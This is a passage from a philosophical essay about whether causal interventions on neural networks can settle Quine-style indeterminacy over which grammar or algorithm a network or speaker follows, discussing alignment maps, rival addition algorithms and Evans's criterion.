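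Whether two grammars are variants or real rivals depends on how much recoding one allows. If a translation must treat each variable separately, P and Q belong to different algorithms. Geiger and colleagues accept freer translations that can mix several variables, and under these a network that still holds all three words might count as having both P and Q. So the dispute about which alignment maps are legitimate is partly about which grammars are really different.

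Some apparent rivals also differ only in how finely they divide a sentence. A grammar that divides "leave Boston in the morning" into three parts on one level leaves out a unit that a finer grammar includes. Dependency trees are often related to constituent trees in the same way. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* reports that 97 per cent of groups in dependency trees also appear in constituent trees, but only 54 per cent of groups in constituent trees appear in dependency trees. In such cases a swap would show whether the extra units exist. If they do, the coarser grammar is incomplete but not wrong about the units it has.

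### Four views of what interventions achieve

The best evidence that interventions can supply the fact Quine thought was missing comes from two networks that Sutter and colleagues trained to follow different algorithms with identical outputs. Linear maps matched each network to its own algorithm. If speakers were like those networks, there would be a fact about which grammar guided them. But in the network that adds three numbers, left-first and right-first addition both pass the intervention test. Chomsky needed a fact that would make one analysis right and the other wrong, and the swaps don't provide one here.

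Perhaps interventions only replace Quine's problem with a similar one, though the two differ in one respect. Quine's grammars agreed about every sentence, whereas the two algorithms for the three-number network make predictions about different interventions, because each experimenter swaps a different sum. Each algorithm correctly predicts the results of its own swaps, and either experimenter can accept the other's result. They conflict only if someone adds that the network follows one algorithm and not the other, which the swaps did not test.

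Chomsky would presumably call this ordinary underdetermination, which more evidence may remove. That describes human speakers well, since nobody has yet made most of the relevant observations. It may also be true of trained networks, where a new task or further training could favour one of two algorithms that had fitted equally well. It is not true of the hand-built network, where we know every weight, every activation and the result of every possible swap, and the two orders of addition still fit equally well. If there is a hidden fact about which one the network follows, it makes no difference to anything the network does or would do, and physicists don't usually posit facts of that kind.

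The remaining view is that several descriptions can be correct at once, each for its own purpose. A linguist might treat "took the book" as a unit to explain how English moves phrases, while a psychologist might treat "the man took" as a unit to explain what a listener understands halfway through the sentence. Geiger and colleagues support something close to this when they say that good explanations depend on the goals and background knowledge of the people who use them. But left-first and right-first addition answer the same question about the same network equally well, so a difference in purpose can't explain why there are two answers. A pluralist also needs to exclude absurd algorithms such as difference-first addition, which fail on new inputs whatever anyone's purposes are.

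Interventions can supply a fact about a network even if several descriptions of it are correct. Each successful alignment is a true description of how the network would respond to certain changes. Whether only one grouping succeeds is a separate fact that varies from network to network.

### Following neither algorithm

Someone could also conclude that a network with two perfect alignments follows neither algorithm. In Quine's terms, both algorithms fit the network's inner workings, but neither guides them. The three-number network makes this plausible, because no unit in it ever holds the sum of two of the numbers. By the same reasoning, a speaker whose brain passed the test for both AB and BC would have neither as a constituent, and Chomsky's question about that speaker would have a false presupposition.

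This reading needs a rule for when an alignment is not enough. Requiring each variable to occupy its own units would also leave the equality-task network with no algorithm. Another rule is that a network follows an algorithm only if no incompatible algorithm also aligns with it. If the three-number network gained a second output for the sum of its first two numbers, right-first addition would fail under rotations, so by this rule the network would begin to follow left-first addition, although its layer and first output had not changed. That sounds odd, but it is defensible if what a state stands for depends on everything the system does with it. Many trained XOR networks might still follow no algorithm by this rule, since Méloux and colleagues found more than one match per network on average.

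Geiger and colleagues would resist both rules, since on their view any alignment gives the control that an explanation should provide. Anyone who wants to exclude some alignments needs a standard other than control. Geiger and colleagues mention two candidates, a theory of which variables are natural and an independent account of what internal states represent. Without one of these, "neither" seems no better supported than "both". The two readings agree about every swap and differ only on what the word "follows" should mean.

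### What is left of Evans's criterion

Evans's criterion fails if alignment maps are unrestricted, because even a network that memorised the hundred sentences separately passes the test for T2. If the maps can only rotate a network's activations, the criterion should still distinguish that network from one that has learned the words.

Even then, Evans's criterion sometimes selects a class of equivalent theories rather than a single one. T2 and the version with names as functions are in the same class, which is only a small problem for Evans, since the two may be one theory in different notations. Three-word sentences could pose a bigger problem. For one speaker, the class might contain only the theory that first combines "likes" with "Harry". For another, it might also contain the theory that first combines "John" with "likes", if that speaker's states resemble the layer that keeps three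 numbers apart. The size of the class depends on the speaker and on which alignment maps we accept. Nobody knows its size for speakers of English, because nobody can yet carry out the swaps that would measure it.
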